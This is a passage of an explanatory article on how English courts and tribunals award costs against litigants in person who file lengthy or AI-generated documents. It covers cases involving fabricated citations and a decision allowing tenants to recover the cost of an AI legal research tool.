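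Under rule 44.4, a judge or costs officer also considers conduct when working out the amount. The rule covers everybody's conduct before and during the case, the value and difficulty of the dispute, and the time the lawyers spent. Again, there is no threshold of unreasonableness. An overlong document could justify a larger bill from the party who had to answer it, but a defendant who ignored sensible attempts to settle might recover less. In practice, the defendant's solicitor needs to have kept good records. The Ministry of Justice's *PRACTICE DIRECTION 44* provides a model statement of costs for cases where the judge fixes the amount quickly, and a solicitor who wants to recover the cost of wasted hours would do well to list them separately.

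Rule 44.11 is the closest match for Buckland's phrase "unreasonable conduct". It applies when the behaviour of a party or lawyer was "unreasonable or improper". The judge can then disallow some or all of the costs that party would have received, or make the party at fault pay costs it caused someone else to incur. So a defendant who wants payment for reading slop has to show that sending it was unreasonable and caused the expense, but does not have to win the case.

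Courts usually take the meaning of "unreasonable" from *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), a case about lawyers' conduct. Sir Thomas Bingham, then master of the rolls, said the "acid test" is whether the conduct "permits of a reasonable explanation". He added that conduct can be unreasonable even when it is "the product of excessive zeal and not improper motive". That could describe a litigant who sincerely wants to make every point a chatbot suggests. But he said conduct is not unreasonable merely because a more cautious lawyer would have acted differently.

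If a person in their first court case files 60 pages because they don't know which ones matter, many judges would accept that explanation. It is no longer credible if a judge has already told them to cut the document to ten pages and they file another 60. Buckland's proposed opening warning would also make the explanation harder to accept, although ignoring a general request to be proportionate is much weaker evidence of unreasonable conduct than ignoring a page limit.

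### The small claims track

Small claims are the biggest gap in Buckland's argument. Under the Ministry of Justice's *PART 27*, a judge may not make one party pay another's costs on the small claims track, with a few exceptions. The loser may have to pay court fees, a small fixed sum for starting the claim, travel expenses, and limited amounts for lost earnings and experts. The judge may also order "further costs" against a party who "has behaved unreasonably". Judges can't use Part 44 to avoid this restriction, because Part 27 limits how the other rules apply to small claims.

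If a driver answers a £100 parking claim with a 40-page AI-written defence and loses, the parking company can recover its court fee and, according to the current Ministry of Justice tables, £50 for starting the claim. It can't recover the cost of its solicitor's time reading the defence unless a judge finds that the driver behaved unreasonably. Such cases could be common, because many county court claims are for less than £500.

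The leading case used to be *Dammermann v Lanyon Bowdler* (2017), where the Court of Appeal held that rejecting a fairly generous settlement offer was not enough to count as unreasonable behaviour. The judges adopted Bingham's acid test but doubted that they could usefully say more, because such cases are "highly fact-sensitive" (quoted in Deka Chambers, *What is “unreasonable behaviour” for the purposes of Small Claims Track Costs?*, 2017). They also thought it would be unfortunate if the risk of costs too easily deterred people from using the small claims track.

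The court went further in *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2026). Orton had claimed about £2,750 over commission that Barclays received on an insurance policy. The bank's solicitors repeatedly invited him to drop the claim and threatened to seek costs. He dropped it 12 days before the trial because he had decided that a barrister's fee would use up anything he won. A district judge found that he had waited unreasonably long and ordered him to pay £2,132.88, and a circuit judge agreed.

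The Court of Appeal reversed the order. Lady Justice Cockerill held that a judge must start from the position that each side pays its own costs, and that a party seeking costs must prove conduct that is "unambiguously unreasonable". She refused to impose a duty to litigate "in an optimal fashion" on a track meant for people with few resources, and worried about "well-resourced parties corresponding their way out of the costs neutral regime". In the Law Gazette, Masood Ahmed and Lal Akhter concluded that the power is now a "tightly confined exception".

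*Orton* did not involve AI or long documents, and it leaves some room for Buckland's approach. Cockerill said that vexatious behaviour, such as starting a claim with no prospect of success, will usually be unreasonable. But people who file too many pages in an arguable case are mostly failing to litigate optimally. The decision also makes it harder for opponents to create liability through warning letters. A bank can't make a customer liable just by writing that the customer's statement is too long and setting a deadline for a shorter one. An instruction from the judge should carry more weight, which supports Buckland's idea that warnings should come from the court.

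Costs orders can also discourage people from dropping weak claims and arguments. The Court of Appeal did not want claimants to be worse off for dropping a claim than for fighting on and losing. By the same reasoning, someone who files nine AI-generated arguments, learns that eight are bad and withdraws them should not fare worse than someone who pursues all nine.

The small claims limit on costs applies only once the court allocates the claim to the small claims track. If a claim ends earlier, rule 46.13 allows, but does not require, a judge assessing costs on the standard basis to limit them to what that track would have allowed. A judge who dismisses a hopeless AI-written claim before allocation therefore has more freedom over costs than one who decides it at a small claims hearing, though litigants in person are unlikely to know this.

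### Fixed costs and personal injury

Most county court claims worth between £10,000 and £100,000 now have fixed costs, with exceptions such as many housing disputes. The loser still pays, but the winner receives a sum from a table, based on the claim's value, its complexity and how far it got. Under the Ministry of Justice's *PART 45*, a judge must normally award "neither more nor less" than that sum. *Fixed Costs in the Fast Track*, the part of the rules for claims up to £25,000, allows only the table's figures and certain expenses. A solicitor who spends ten extra hours dealing with slop therefore gets the same amount as one who spends none, and the rule about extra work caused by the payer makes no difference.

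A party can ask the judge to adjust the fixed costs if the other side behaved unreasonably, which here means "conduct for which there is no reasonable explanation". The costs go up by 50% if the unreasonable party is paying them and down by 50% if that party is receiving them. This rule is crude because a judge who thinks a litigant was somewhat unreasonable has to choose between no adjustment and a large one, and the adjustment is the same however much time the litigant wasted.

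The winner may also ask for more than the fixed sum in "exceptional circumstances". But if the judge assesses the costs at less than 20% above the fixed sum, the winner gets no more than the fixed sum. A winner who fails to show exceptional circumstances may also have to pay the costs of the attempt. A solicitor would probably try this only after doing several thousand pounds' worth of extra work, and would have to explain why long filings were exceptional when Buckland and others say they are becoming normal.

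Personal injury claimants have further protection. Judges can order them to pay costs, but a defendant can normally collect only up to the total of any damages, costs and interest due to the claimant. A claimant who loses outright usually pays nothing. The protection covers clinical negligence claims. In April 2026, the law firm Browne Jacobson warned that chatbots produce convincing arguments about medical causation in such claims without the patient's records.

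The claimant loses the protection if the court strikes out the case because it has no reasonable grounds, because it is an abuse of process, or because the claimant's conduct is likely to obstruct a just outcome. A defendant can also ask permission to collect its costs in full if a judge finds the claim "fundamentally dishonest". Browne Jacobson suggested that AI-assisted exaggeration and inconsistency could support these arguments. That is possible, but a claimant who overlooks a chatbot's invention has not obviously been dishonest. A claimant who files 500 rambling pages but is honest and loses at trial will probably still pay nothing towards the defendant's costs.

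### Employment tribunals and children cases

Employment tribunals have used new rules since 6 January 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joint ET Presidents letter to user groups* (2024). Each side normally pays its own costs. But under Rule 74, quoted in *Mr M Saleh v Global Support Services UK Ltd*, a tribunal "must consider" a costs order if a party has acted "vexatiously, abusively, disruptively or otherwise unreasonably", or if a claim or response had no reasonable prospect of success. It can still decide against one. The rule covers how someone conducts any part of a case, so it could apply to a single bloated application.

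In *Barnsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Yerrakalva* (2011), the Court of Appeal told tribunals to look at the whole picture and identify the conduct, what was unreasonable about it and what effects it had. This approach suits AI slop fairly well, because an employer can point to the hours it spent without having to match every page to an item on a bill. The barrister Joseph England, in *‘Unreasonableness’*, thought *Dammermann* was useful in employment tribunals too, because the two tests use similar language. But since *Orton*, lawyers have had to be more careful about applying decisions from one system in another.

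A tribunal can set the amount of a costs order itself, up to £20,000. A larger amount requires a detailed assessment, in which a judge goes through the bill. In March 2026, a tribunal ordered the claimant in *Mohammed Razwan v Hallo Healthcare Group Aurelius* to pay £18,750 after finding that his claims had no reasonable prospects of success and that he had conducted them in a "scandalous, unreasonable and vexatious" way.

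The tribunal may consider what the person facing the order can afford, which matters most when the sums are large. A 2025 appeal published by The National Archives concerned a £210,000 order, and one issue was whether the tribunal had overlooked almost £200,000 of the claimant's debts. The person facing the order has to show that they can't pay. In *Mr M Khan v Chief Constable of Bedfordshire Police*, a tribunal noted that fairness may require it to make sure a litigant in person understands this, at least when the order could be large.

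Employment tribunals hardly ever award costs. *Cost Orders in the Employment Tribunal*, a law firm's article, reports 192 awards in 2023/24 compared with 97,489 new cases, or about one award for every 500 cases. The median award was £3,000. The count may miss some awards because the tribunals were changing computer systems, but awards would still be rare even if the true number were several times higher. *Costs in Employment Tribunal claims*, by the charity Working Families, also describes orders against claimants as exceptional, though it advises claimants to think carefully about any costs warning they receive.

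The property tribunal, which hears cases such as disputes between leaseholders and freeholders, can order costs when someone has acted unreasonably in bringing, defending or conducting a case. In *Willow Court v Alexander* (2016), its appeal tribunal reserved this power for the clearest cases. In *Lea v GP Ilfracombe* (2024), the Court of Appeal said that behaviour need not amount to harassment to be unreasonable.

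In cases about children, judges normally make no order for costs, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Re S* (2015) that they may order costs against a parent who has behaved reprehensibly or taken an unreasonable stance. A parent who files a long chatbot-written statement out of anxiety about losing contact with a child would rarely meet that test, though it might cover a parent who used a chatbot to bombard the other with applications.

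| Forum | Default rule | Conduct that can change it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, and county court claims over about £100,000 | Loser pays | Any relevant conduct; rule 44.11 requires unreasonable or improper conduct | Costs must be reasonable and, on the standard basis, proportionate |
| Most county court claims from £10,000 to £100,000 | Loser pays a fixed sum | Conduct with no reasonable explanation | Increase or reduction of 50% |
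| Small claims track | Each side pays its own lawyers | "Unambiguously unreasonable" behaviour | Only the further costs that the judge assesses |
| Personal injury claims | Losing claimant usually pays nothing | Conduct that leads to striking out, or fundamental dishonesty | Otherwise, defendant collects only up to what the claimant is due |
| Employment tribunals | Each side pays its own costs | Vexatious, abusive, disruptive or otherwise unreasonable conduct, or a case with no reasonable prospects | £20,000 without detailed assessment; tribunal may consider ability to pay |
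| Property tribunal | Each side pays its own costs | Unreasonable conduct | The clearest cases |
| Children cases | Usually no order | Reprehensible behaviour or an unreasonable stance | Judge's discretion |

### Do litigants in person have to meet the same standard?

Litigants in person mostly have to follow the same procedural rules as represented parties. In *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP* (2018), Mark Barton, who was representing himself, emailed the document that starts a claim to his opponent's solicitors the day before his time for delivering it ran out. The rules required him to check first that they would accept it by email, and he had not. The Supreme Court refused to excuse the mistake by three votes to two, according to the New Law Journal's *Overriding objective trumps LiPs* (2018).

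Lord Sumption said that lacking a lawyer will often justify allowances in how a judge manages a case or runs a hearing, but will not usually justify "a lower standard of compliance with rules or orders" (quoted in Rosling King LLP's *Dispute Resolution Update Barton v Wright Hassall LLP 2018 UKSC 12*, 2018). Litigants should find out which rules apply to the step they are about to take unless those rules are "particularly inaccessible or obscure" (reported in the Local Government Lawyer's *Litigants in person must get familiar with rules, practice directions*).

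*Barton* was about missing a formal requirement, but the Court of Appeal took much the same approach to costs in *Dammermann*. It said that "unreasonably" means the same thing for litigants in person as for lawyers, and that neither should be better or worse off. The test in *Willow Court* is slightly more lenient because it is based on what a reasonable person "in the position of the party" would have done. Someone without legal training may have a reasonable explanation for a mistake that would be inexcusable for a solicitor.

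These cases support Buckland's proposal more for some kinds of slop than for others. Barton could have looked up the rule on service by email, and a litigant can be expected to obey a judge's order limiting a statement to ten pages. A duty to be "proportionate" is much harder for a layperson to apply, and the chatbot that wrote the document may well tell them they have complied.

### Lawyers and companies that sell AI drafts

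Under section 51, judges can also make a wasted costs order, which requires a lawyer to pay personally for costs that result from an "improper, unreasonable or negligent" act or omission. Under *Ridehalgh*, the judge must consider whether the lawyer was at fault in one of these ways, whether this caused unnecessary costs, and whether it is just in the circumstances to make the lawyer pay. The judge must first give the lawyer a chance to respond. Negligence alone is enough, so a solicitor who carelessly files a chatbot's irrelevant pages is more exposed than a litigant in person who does the same. Employment tribunals have a similar power under rule 78 of their own rules, as 33 Bedford Row's *Costs orders* points out.

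A company that sells AI-drafted claims to the public probably falls outside this power. Section 51 covers legal "or other" representatives, but defines them as people exercising a right to speak in court or to conduct litigation for a party. Selling someone a document that they file themselves involves neither. A company that filed claims for its customers without authorisation would be a harder case, because it would be doing a representative's work without the right to do it.

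A judge might be able to make such a company pay through a non-party costs order, because the court's "full power" to decide who pays extends to people outside the case. Under rule 46.2, the judge would have to add the company to the proceedings for costs purposes and give it a reasonable opportunity to attend a hearing. In *Dymocks Franchise Systems v Todd* (2004), the Privy Council said that such orders are generally appropriate against someone who funds a case and also controls it or stands to benefit from it.

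An ordinary chatbot subscription looks very different from that, because the provider gets the same monthly fee whether the customer wins, loses or never sues, and it doesn't decide what the customer files. A company that advertised for claimants, generated their claims, directed the cases and took 30% of any damages would be much closer. In personal injury cases, the rules already let a judge order costs against someone other than the claimant if the claim was made for that person's financial benefit.

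No English court appears to have decided whether a seller of AI-drafted claims can be liable in this way. In a small claim, the company could also argue that once the judge had added it as a party, it too had the usual protection against costs. In any case, a defendant who has wasted £2,000 would be unwise to spend £10,000 pursuing a software company, possibly a foreign one, though a bank facing thousands of claims from the same website might think it worthwhile.

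### Ten hours of wasted work

Suppose a defendant's solicitor spends ten extra hours answering irrelevant AI-written pages from a litigant in person. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guideline hourly rates 2026* suggests £247 an hour for a solicitor outside London with more than four years' experience, so the extra work would cost £2,470 before VAT. For the most senior solicitors in the most expensive part of London, the same work would cost £5,790.

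If the claim is for £5,000 on the small claims track, the defendant ordinarily recovers none of the £2,470, even after winning. If the judge finds that sending the pages was unambiguously unreasonable, the defendant could recover up to the full amount. But the defendant has to prove it, which might take a solicitor another few hours. The bank in *Orton* won a similar sum from the district judge, then lost it in the Court of Appeal after senior barristers had argued for a full day. The court made no order for the costs of the appeal.

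Now suppose the claim is for £20,000, in the lowest of the four complexity bands for fixed costs, and the defendant wins at trial. The table gives £3,923 for the case and £2,168 for the advocate, a total of £6,091. The ten extra hours add nothing to this. If the judge finds that the claimant behaved unreasonably, the 50% increase adds about £3,046, which is more than those hours cost. The increase would be the same if the solicitor had spent 30 extra hours, at a cost of £7,410. If the defendant loses, the claimant's fixed costs are at most two-thirds of £6,091, or about £4,061, and a finding of unreasonable behaviour would halve them.

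For a £150,000 claim without fixed costs, the judge assesses the hours spent. A judge who thought a competent solicitor needed only six of the ten hours would allow £1,482 on the standard basis. On the indemnity basis, the defendant might get nearly all of the £2,470, because the judge would resolve doubts about the other four hours in its favour. A defendant who lost the case would recover these costs only if the judge penalised the claimant's conduct under rule 44.2 or 44.11.

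By default, an employer in an employment tribunal recovers no costs, even if it wins. If the tribunal finds the claimant's conduct unreasonable, it must consider a costs order and could award the full £2,470 without a detailed assessment. It could also award less, or nothing, because the claimant has lost their job and can't afford to pay. The employer's claim is below the median award of £3,000, but very few employers get an award.

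## How have courts treated unrepresented litigants who misuse AI?

When litigants in person have misused AI, courts and tribunals have mostly disregarded the false material and warned the litigant. Costs orders are rare, and the clearest English example is for only £750. But the duty on these litigants has become stricter. In September 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that everyone must check AI-generated material, a duty that the High Court had stated for lawyers the year before. Two months later, a High Court judge ordered a housing association to pay for the AI research tool that two tenants had used to defeat it.

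### The duty to check

The leading decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man, had challenged Haringey council over housing, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. An earlier judge had called this improper, unreasonable and negligent, as Scottish Legal News reported in *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*. He had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs.

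In the other case, the fake citations came from the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing a bank and admitted that public AI tools had produced them. His solicitor relied on this research without checking it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Some of the authorities were fictitious, and others were real but did not contain the passages that the claimant's side had quoted from them.

On 6 June 2025 the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers AI research done by others, so Al-Haroun's solicitor was responsible for his client's mistakes. But the duty is a professional one, so nobody on Al-Haroun's side owed it when he returned to the High Court without a lawyer 12 days later, in *Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor* (2025).

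Judges hold lawyers to this duty even when little money is at stake. *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), in the County Court at Dudley, began as a small claim about the return of goods. The claimant's solicitors filed three appeal documents that gave wrong references or cited real cases on unrelated points. One document contained the stray comment "your client was a litigant in person", which looked like AI-generated advice to the solicitor. The opponent's barrister spotted the errors. Judge Grimshaw required the responsible solicitor to come to court and explain himself. The judge accepted that the solicitor was remorseful, but called the failure "inexcusable on the part of a professionally qualified lawyer".

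Litigants in person have no professional qualification to live up to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI in the Courtroom* that some cannot be expected to know that an authority is false, or how to find the real one. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, Taiwo had a litigation friend, someone who conducts a case for a person who can't do so alone, and her side relied on cases that did not exist. According to Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases*, the High Court judge said that false citations are "just as unsatisfactory" from a litigant in person or a litigation friend as from a lawyer, but that the sanction may differ.

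The Employment Appeal Tribunal went further in the case of Terence Hancox, who appealed after a tribunal struck out his claim. He used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, according to the summary in Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*. The argument ran to 132,000 words, and he left his opponents to find its errors. The appeal tribunal held that the duty in *Ayinde* applies to everyone, and warned that it may refuse to accept such documents in future.

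Hancox's skeleton argument was 300 pages long. At two minutes a page, a solicitor would need ten hours to read it once, not counting time spent looking up the cases. Hancox could have asked an AI for another 300 pages the same evening.

The warning about refusing documents is probably more relevant to Buckland's main complaint than the duty to check. A litigant could verify all 132,000 words and still send the other side ten hours of reading. If the tribunal refuses the document at the start, nobody has to read it or argue later about who should pay.

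A duty to check citations is reasonable up to a point. Anyone can search for a judgment on The National Archives' free website and usually discover within a few minutes that a case does not exist. Subtler errors take longer to find. Doughty Street Chambers' *Ayinde principles and AI hallucinations at the UKIPO* describes a dispute at the Intellectual Property Office in which one document cited only real cases but attributed three invented quotations to them. Another document briefly summarised what cases had decided, and some of the summaries were apparently wrong. A layperson can search a judgment for a quotation, but needs some legal skill to tell whether a two-line summary is fair.

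Asking a chatbot the same question again does not verify its answer. *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026), a round-up by the solicitor Giles Peaker on the housing law blog Nearly Legal, describes a judge who suspected that a landlord had used AI. The judge typed the legal question into Microsoft's Copilot several times, with and without a question mark and on two devices. Copilot kept citing the same real case, sometimes with its genuine reference and sometimes with an invented Court of Appeal one. It also repeated the same confident answer on the law, which Peaker considered wrong.

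Employment tribunals must follow the Employment Appeal Tribunal, but the county court and the High Court do not have to. The decision could still make it harder for a litigant there to argue that failing to check was reasonable. In guidance of 22 June 2026, the employment tribunals had already made clear that they would treat fabricated authorities seriously. In *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know*, McIlveen advises employers' solicitors to verify every authority and to send costs warnings for unreasonable conduct.

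### Few litigants in person have had to pay

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases with false citations that AI produced or may have produced. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalled knowing of only two or three in February 2025. By late October 2026 he had listed 100. He provisionally attributed 64 to litigants in person, among whom he counted unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves, and 18 to lawyers or law firms. The rest were mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected or disputed, and Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes more mistakes.

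The list gives a fair idea of where judges are encountering the problem. Employment tribunals account for 24 entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21 and the Upper Tribunal for 16. Between them, these tribunals hear disputes about work, tax, immigration and property, among other things, and in most of their cases each side pays its own costs. The High Court accounts for 17 entries and the county court for only five. The county court hears far more civil cases than the High Court, but few of its judgments are published, so Lee probably never learns of most of the fake citations there.

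The clearest costs order against litigants in person comes from *Holloway v Beckles* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal dispute about two garages near Southampton. Sharon Holloway complained that her neighbours, Adam and Kayleigh Beckles, had broken their lease by fitting an electric car charger and turning the garages into an office and gym. The couple's witness statements cited three cases that did not exist. The tribunal was already suspicious of the cases when Holloway's barrister raised the matter.

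The tribunal accepted that Mr Beckles had relied on computer programs and had not meant to mislead anyone, but thought this made the matter only a little less serious. It found that citing the fake cases was still unreasonable conduct because this undermined litigation in the tribunal. It ordered the couple to pay £750, half of the barrister's fee for the hearing, within 28 days. The tribunal said the order should be proportionate to the extra costs the fake cases had caused, but it did not explain why three citations accounted for half the fee. Its reasons on costs don't discuss what the couple could afford.

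The dispute between the neighbours was unusually bitter, and Holloway had asked for costs on much wider grounds, including name-calling and a refusal to deal with her solicitors. The tribunal rejected these other grounds. The insults were unacceptable but came before the case started, and nobody has to correspond with an opponent's solicitor. The tribunal ordered the couple to pay costs under this power only for the fake cases that came from their use of AI.

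This was harsher than Buckland's distinction between uninformed and irresponsible use would suggest. There is no sign that the Beckleses knew the cases were fake before the other side pointed it out, so under his approach they might have received only a warning.

The tribunal was much more lenient about irrelevant citations than fabricated ones. Mr Beckles had also cited several real cases, including one about soundproofing council flats and another about which of two mortgages took priority. The tribunal found that these cases did not help him and rejected his arguments, but did not treat them as unreasonable conduct. Holloway's barrister presumably still had to spend time reading the cases.

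The couple may have to pay more than the £750, because the lease made them liable for the landlord's costs of enforcing it. The tribunal told Holloway that she could apply separately for those costs. Such a clause can be worth far more to a landlord than an order for unreasonable conduct, and it applies whether or not anyone used a chatbot.

Two larger costs awards are easy to mistake for AI sanctions. In *Taiwo*, the judge ordered costs on the indemnity basis after finding that Taiwo had been dishonest about core parts of a £2 million injury claim, according to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*. Later orders made the litigation friend and a solicitor responsible for costs as well. The fake citations came to light after the first order.

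The other case is the Employment Tribunals' *Thompson v Cepac Limited* (2026), in which an unsuccessful job applicant had to pay £20,000 in costs. The employer sought costs for his abusive and excessive correspondence, disobeyed orders and missed hearings, regardless of how he wrote the emails, so the case isn't an example of a penalty for using AI.

*Thompson* shows what it can take for a tribunal to punish a litigant for the volume of his correspondence. By the employer's count, the claimant sent the tribunal 79 emails in about six weeks. A judge who could normally deal with 20 to 30 files or applications a day spent three hours on this file, which then had 1,941 pages and had grown to 2,504 six weeks later. Two judges had warned him about excessive correspondence, and one had restricted what he could write about. The tribunal had also told him to provide details of his finances if he wanted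 it to consider them, and he did not. Few people who file one overlong AI-written statement will have behaved like this.

Holloway's £750 is therefore almost the only example of a litigant in person being made to pay for AI-generated material. The £2,000 payments in *Ayinde* came from lawyers. Judges have seldom made litigants in person pay despite dozens of chances to do so, which gives Buckland some support.

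But counting published orders probably understates how many people have paid. In the High Court, a litigant in person who cites fake cases and loses will usually have to pay the winner's costs anyway. Those costs can include the time lawyers spent looking for the fake cases, which no separate order would record. Judges also often decide costs after the main judgment, in unpublished rulings. Some opponents never ask for costs, perhaps because they doubt the litigant has any money.

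### Warnings and other responses

Courts most often point out the problem and move on. The 47 pages of repetitive documents described earlier came from *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, an employment case. The Law Gazette reported that the judge understood why people find AI tempting and responded with advice. The case is the best English example of the filings Buckland complained about, because the problem was length and repetition rather than invented law.

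Tax judges have been similarly patient. City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that Rafique, a former restaurant owner and company director whom HM Revenue and Customs was pursuing over VAT, sent the tribunal several AI-generated messages and skeleton arguments without checking them. Some cited fabricated cases, while others cited real cases for propositions they did not support. The judge dismissed his appeal but took no action for contempt of court, and said he understood why a litigant in person might think AI could help.

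Another taxpayer, Gunnarsson, cited invented cases while trying to keep payments from a pandemic support scheme. The Upper Tribunal ruled that he had to repay the money. The judge warned that the tribunal "may take such matters very seriously" in an appropriate case, according to Scottish Legal News. The Court of Appeal also responded mildly in *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, a family case.

These litigants seem to have lost mostly because they were wrong about tax or benefits, rather than because they misused AI. If judges simply ignore fake cases, someone with a strong claim can file them and still win.

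Some unrepresented parties are also much better placed to check AI output than a worried parent or a bankrupt restaurateur. Peaker was surprised that landlords had caused more trouble than leaseholders in the property cases he collected. In one appeal, the director of a hotel company relied on a long quotation from an earlier decision about whether a microwave counts as cooking facilities. The passage was not in that decision, and the director eventually accepted that AI had produced it. The Upper Tribunal does not appear to have taken further action.

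Tribunals dealt more severely with Assethold, a company that owns freeholds, as 2025 went on. In July, the First-tier Tribunal found that ten citations in the company's grounds of appeal were fictitious or irrelevant, but apparently only dismissed the appeal. In October, a judge found that the company had used AI in another case without checking the results. The man presenting its case had qualified as a solicitor, though he wasn't acting as one, and the judge raised concerns about his conduct with a more senior judge.

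In November, the company relied on an authority that apparently did not exist and two that did not support its argument. The judge told it to explain itself in a witness statement and to provide a copy of an authority supporting its main point. It did neither, so he barred it from taking further part in the case. The tribunal then decided that the opposing residents' company did not have to pay the disputed insurance costs. Nearly Legal concluded that tribunals were quickly becoming more severe.

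Barring a party can hurt it more than a £750 costs order, and nobody has to work out how many hours the fake citations wasted. The November order was fair because the judge had first ordered an explanation by a deadline. A company that ignores such an order has behaved much worse than a litigant who apologises at the hearing. But barring Assethold did not compensate its opponent, the residents' company, which still had to apply separately if it wanted costs.

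The language in Irish decisions has been stronger. In October 2025 the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes in Ireland, dealt with fabricated authorities in a claim against Ryanair. McIlveen reports that it called the conduct an "abuse of process". An English tribunal that called such conduct an abuse of process would struggle to find it reasonable, but could still decline to order costs.

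### The tenants who recovered the cost of their AI

In *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association*, the costs rules benefited litigants who had used AI. The tenants, a couple in their seventies, could lose their home if they broke the conditions of a suspended possession order that their housing association had obtained. The dispute was about a few words in the tenancy agreement, and whether the association could use the couple's electricity charge to recover the cost of powering communal facilities.

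The couple could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) reports that they borrowed money from Mr Hitchens's brother and paid £124 a month for a year's subscription to an AI legal research service, £1,488 in total. They used its specialist legal agent to find authorities, research the law and prepare their submissions. Mr Justice Sweeting ruled in their favour on the electricity charge. The association agreed that the possession order could not stand and that it should pay the couple's costs, but objected to paying for the subscription.

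No earlier decision directly covered the point. The couple first argued that the subscription was a payment for legal services, which rule 46.5 allows litigants in person to recover. Sweeting rejected this on 19 November 2026. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) quotes his explanation that the subscription was "expenditure incurred by the appellants in carrying out their own legal work".

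They also argued that the subscription was a disbursement, meaning a payment to an outsider for something the case needs, such as a court fee or an expert's report. The winner can usually recover reasonable disbursements. The association said the subscription was an overhead, like a solicitor's office rent or a litigant's laptop, which the winner cannot charge to the loser as a separate item. It also warned that allowing the claim would widen the range of expenses litigants in person can recover.

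Sweeting asked whether the subscription was properly a disbursement and whether the couple had spent the money reasonably and proportionately on this case. Courts had taken the same approach to earlier technology, such as electronic document platforms, and he did not think AI needed its own category. He also thought it would be "an odd outcome" if lawyers could use their AI systems in litigation while litigants in person were in effect unable to use similar ones.

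The couple's circumstances were unusually favourable. They had taken out the subscription for this case and borrowed to pay for it, so the subscription looked much less like an overhead. The issues were mainly legal, which made a research tool useful, and the consequences of losing were serious. They had also chosen a specialist service over a free or general chatbot. Sweeting found their arguments "careful, reasonably focused and ultimately successful", and said the tool had made a real contribution to presenting their case.

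He stressed that other litigants would not automatically recover the cost of such subscriptions. Someone who already pays for a general chatbot and uses it for recipes as well as a court case would have a much weaker claim. The claim would also be much weaker if the tool produced 200 irrelevant pages, because the expense would be hard to call reasonable. A litigant who loses will normally recover nothing, however good the research was.

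The association fared reasonably well. £1,488 pays for about six hours of an experienced solicitor's time at the guideline rate outside London, and a solicitor would probably have needed longer to research and argue the appeal. Sweeting also substantially reduced the couple's claim for their own time.

The decision is broadly consistent with Buckland's proposal. He wants costs to depend on how people use AI, and Sweeting rewarded a couple for using it carefully. But the decision is a weak incentive for most people. Litigants who use free chatbots have no fee to reclaim, and those who choose a £124 monthly subscription instead have to pay upfront and can recover the money only if they win.

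AI could also affect how much a litigant in person has to pay for filing too much. A litigant billed for ten hours of the other side's reading might argue that the solicitor could have used AI to summarise the documents in minutes. Courts have so far been unreceptive to similar arguments. Lee describes a 2026 Patents Court case in which one side argued that the other's budget for document disclosure should be smaller because AI should make the work cheaper. Mr Justice Richards refused to cut the budget on that basis. In October 2026 an American appeals court rejected the argument that lawyers who used AI should have billed fewer hours, because nobody had produced evidence for it. A litigant in person would need to show that AI could have saved the solicitor time on those particular documents, and that it would have been safe to rely on the summary.

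## Would the risk of a costs order change what people file?

The risk of a costs order should put off some weak claims, provided the people bringing them know about the rule, judge their chances sensibly and have money to lose. It does much less to discourage long documents, because judges will rarely charge for the extra pages and many people who file them couldn't pay in full. The best field evidence comes from Florida in the 1980s, where malpractice claims seem to have improved under a loser-pays rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether costs orders change what people file with a chatbot's help.

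### When a claim is worth bringing

Economists usually treat a lawsuit as a bet. Let *p* be the claimant's chance of winning, *J* the award, *A* the claimant's own costs and *B* the opponent's. Under a loser-pays rule, a claimant who wins receives *J* and pays no costs, while one who loses pays *A* + *B*. The claim is therefore worth bringing when

*pJ* > (1 − *p*)(*A* + *B*)

In *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared this with the usual American rule. Under that rule, each side pays its own costs, so the claim is worth bringing when *pJ* > *A*.

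Suppose the award would be £20,000, each side's lawyers would cost £12,000, and the loser pays both sides' costs. The claimant risks £24,000 to win £20,000, and needs about a 55% chance of winning to break even. If a chatbot does the claimant's legal work for free, the claimant risks only the opponent's £12,000, and the break-even chance falls to 37.5%. If the claimant also has so little money that the opponent could collect only £1,000, it falls to about 5%.

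| Claimant | Break-even chance if each side pays its own costs | Break-even chance under loser-pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a lawyer £12,000 | 60% | 55% |
| Uses AI for free | Any chance above zero | 37.5% |
| Uses AI for free and can pay only £1,000 | Any chance above zero | About 5% |

When both sides pay lawyers, the costs rule makes little difference in this example. Loser-pays even encourages some claims, because claimants who expect to win also expect to recover their own costs. Shavell (2003) showed in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* that it encourages claims whose chance of success is above *B*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is the claimant's costs and *B* the defendant's, and discourages the rest. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. As *A* falls to zero, the threshold rises to 100%, because a claimant who has spent nothing has no costs to recover. For someone who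 drafts for free, loser-pays can only deter, and in this simple model nothing else does. This is probably the best theoretical argument for Buckland's proposal.

The same formula applies to defendants, who make up most litigants in person in the county court. For them, *J* is the sum they would owe if they conceded the claim, and *p* is the chance that their defence succeeds.

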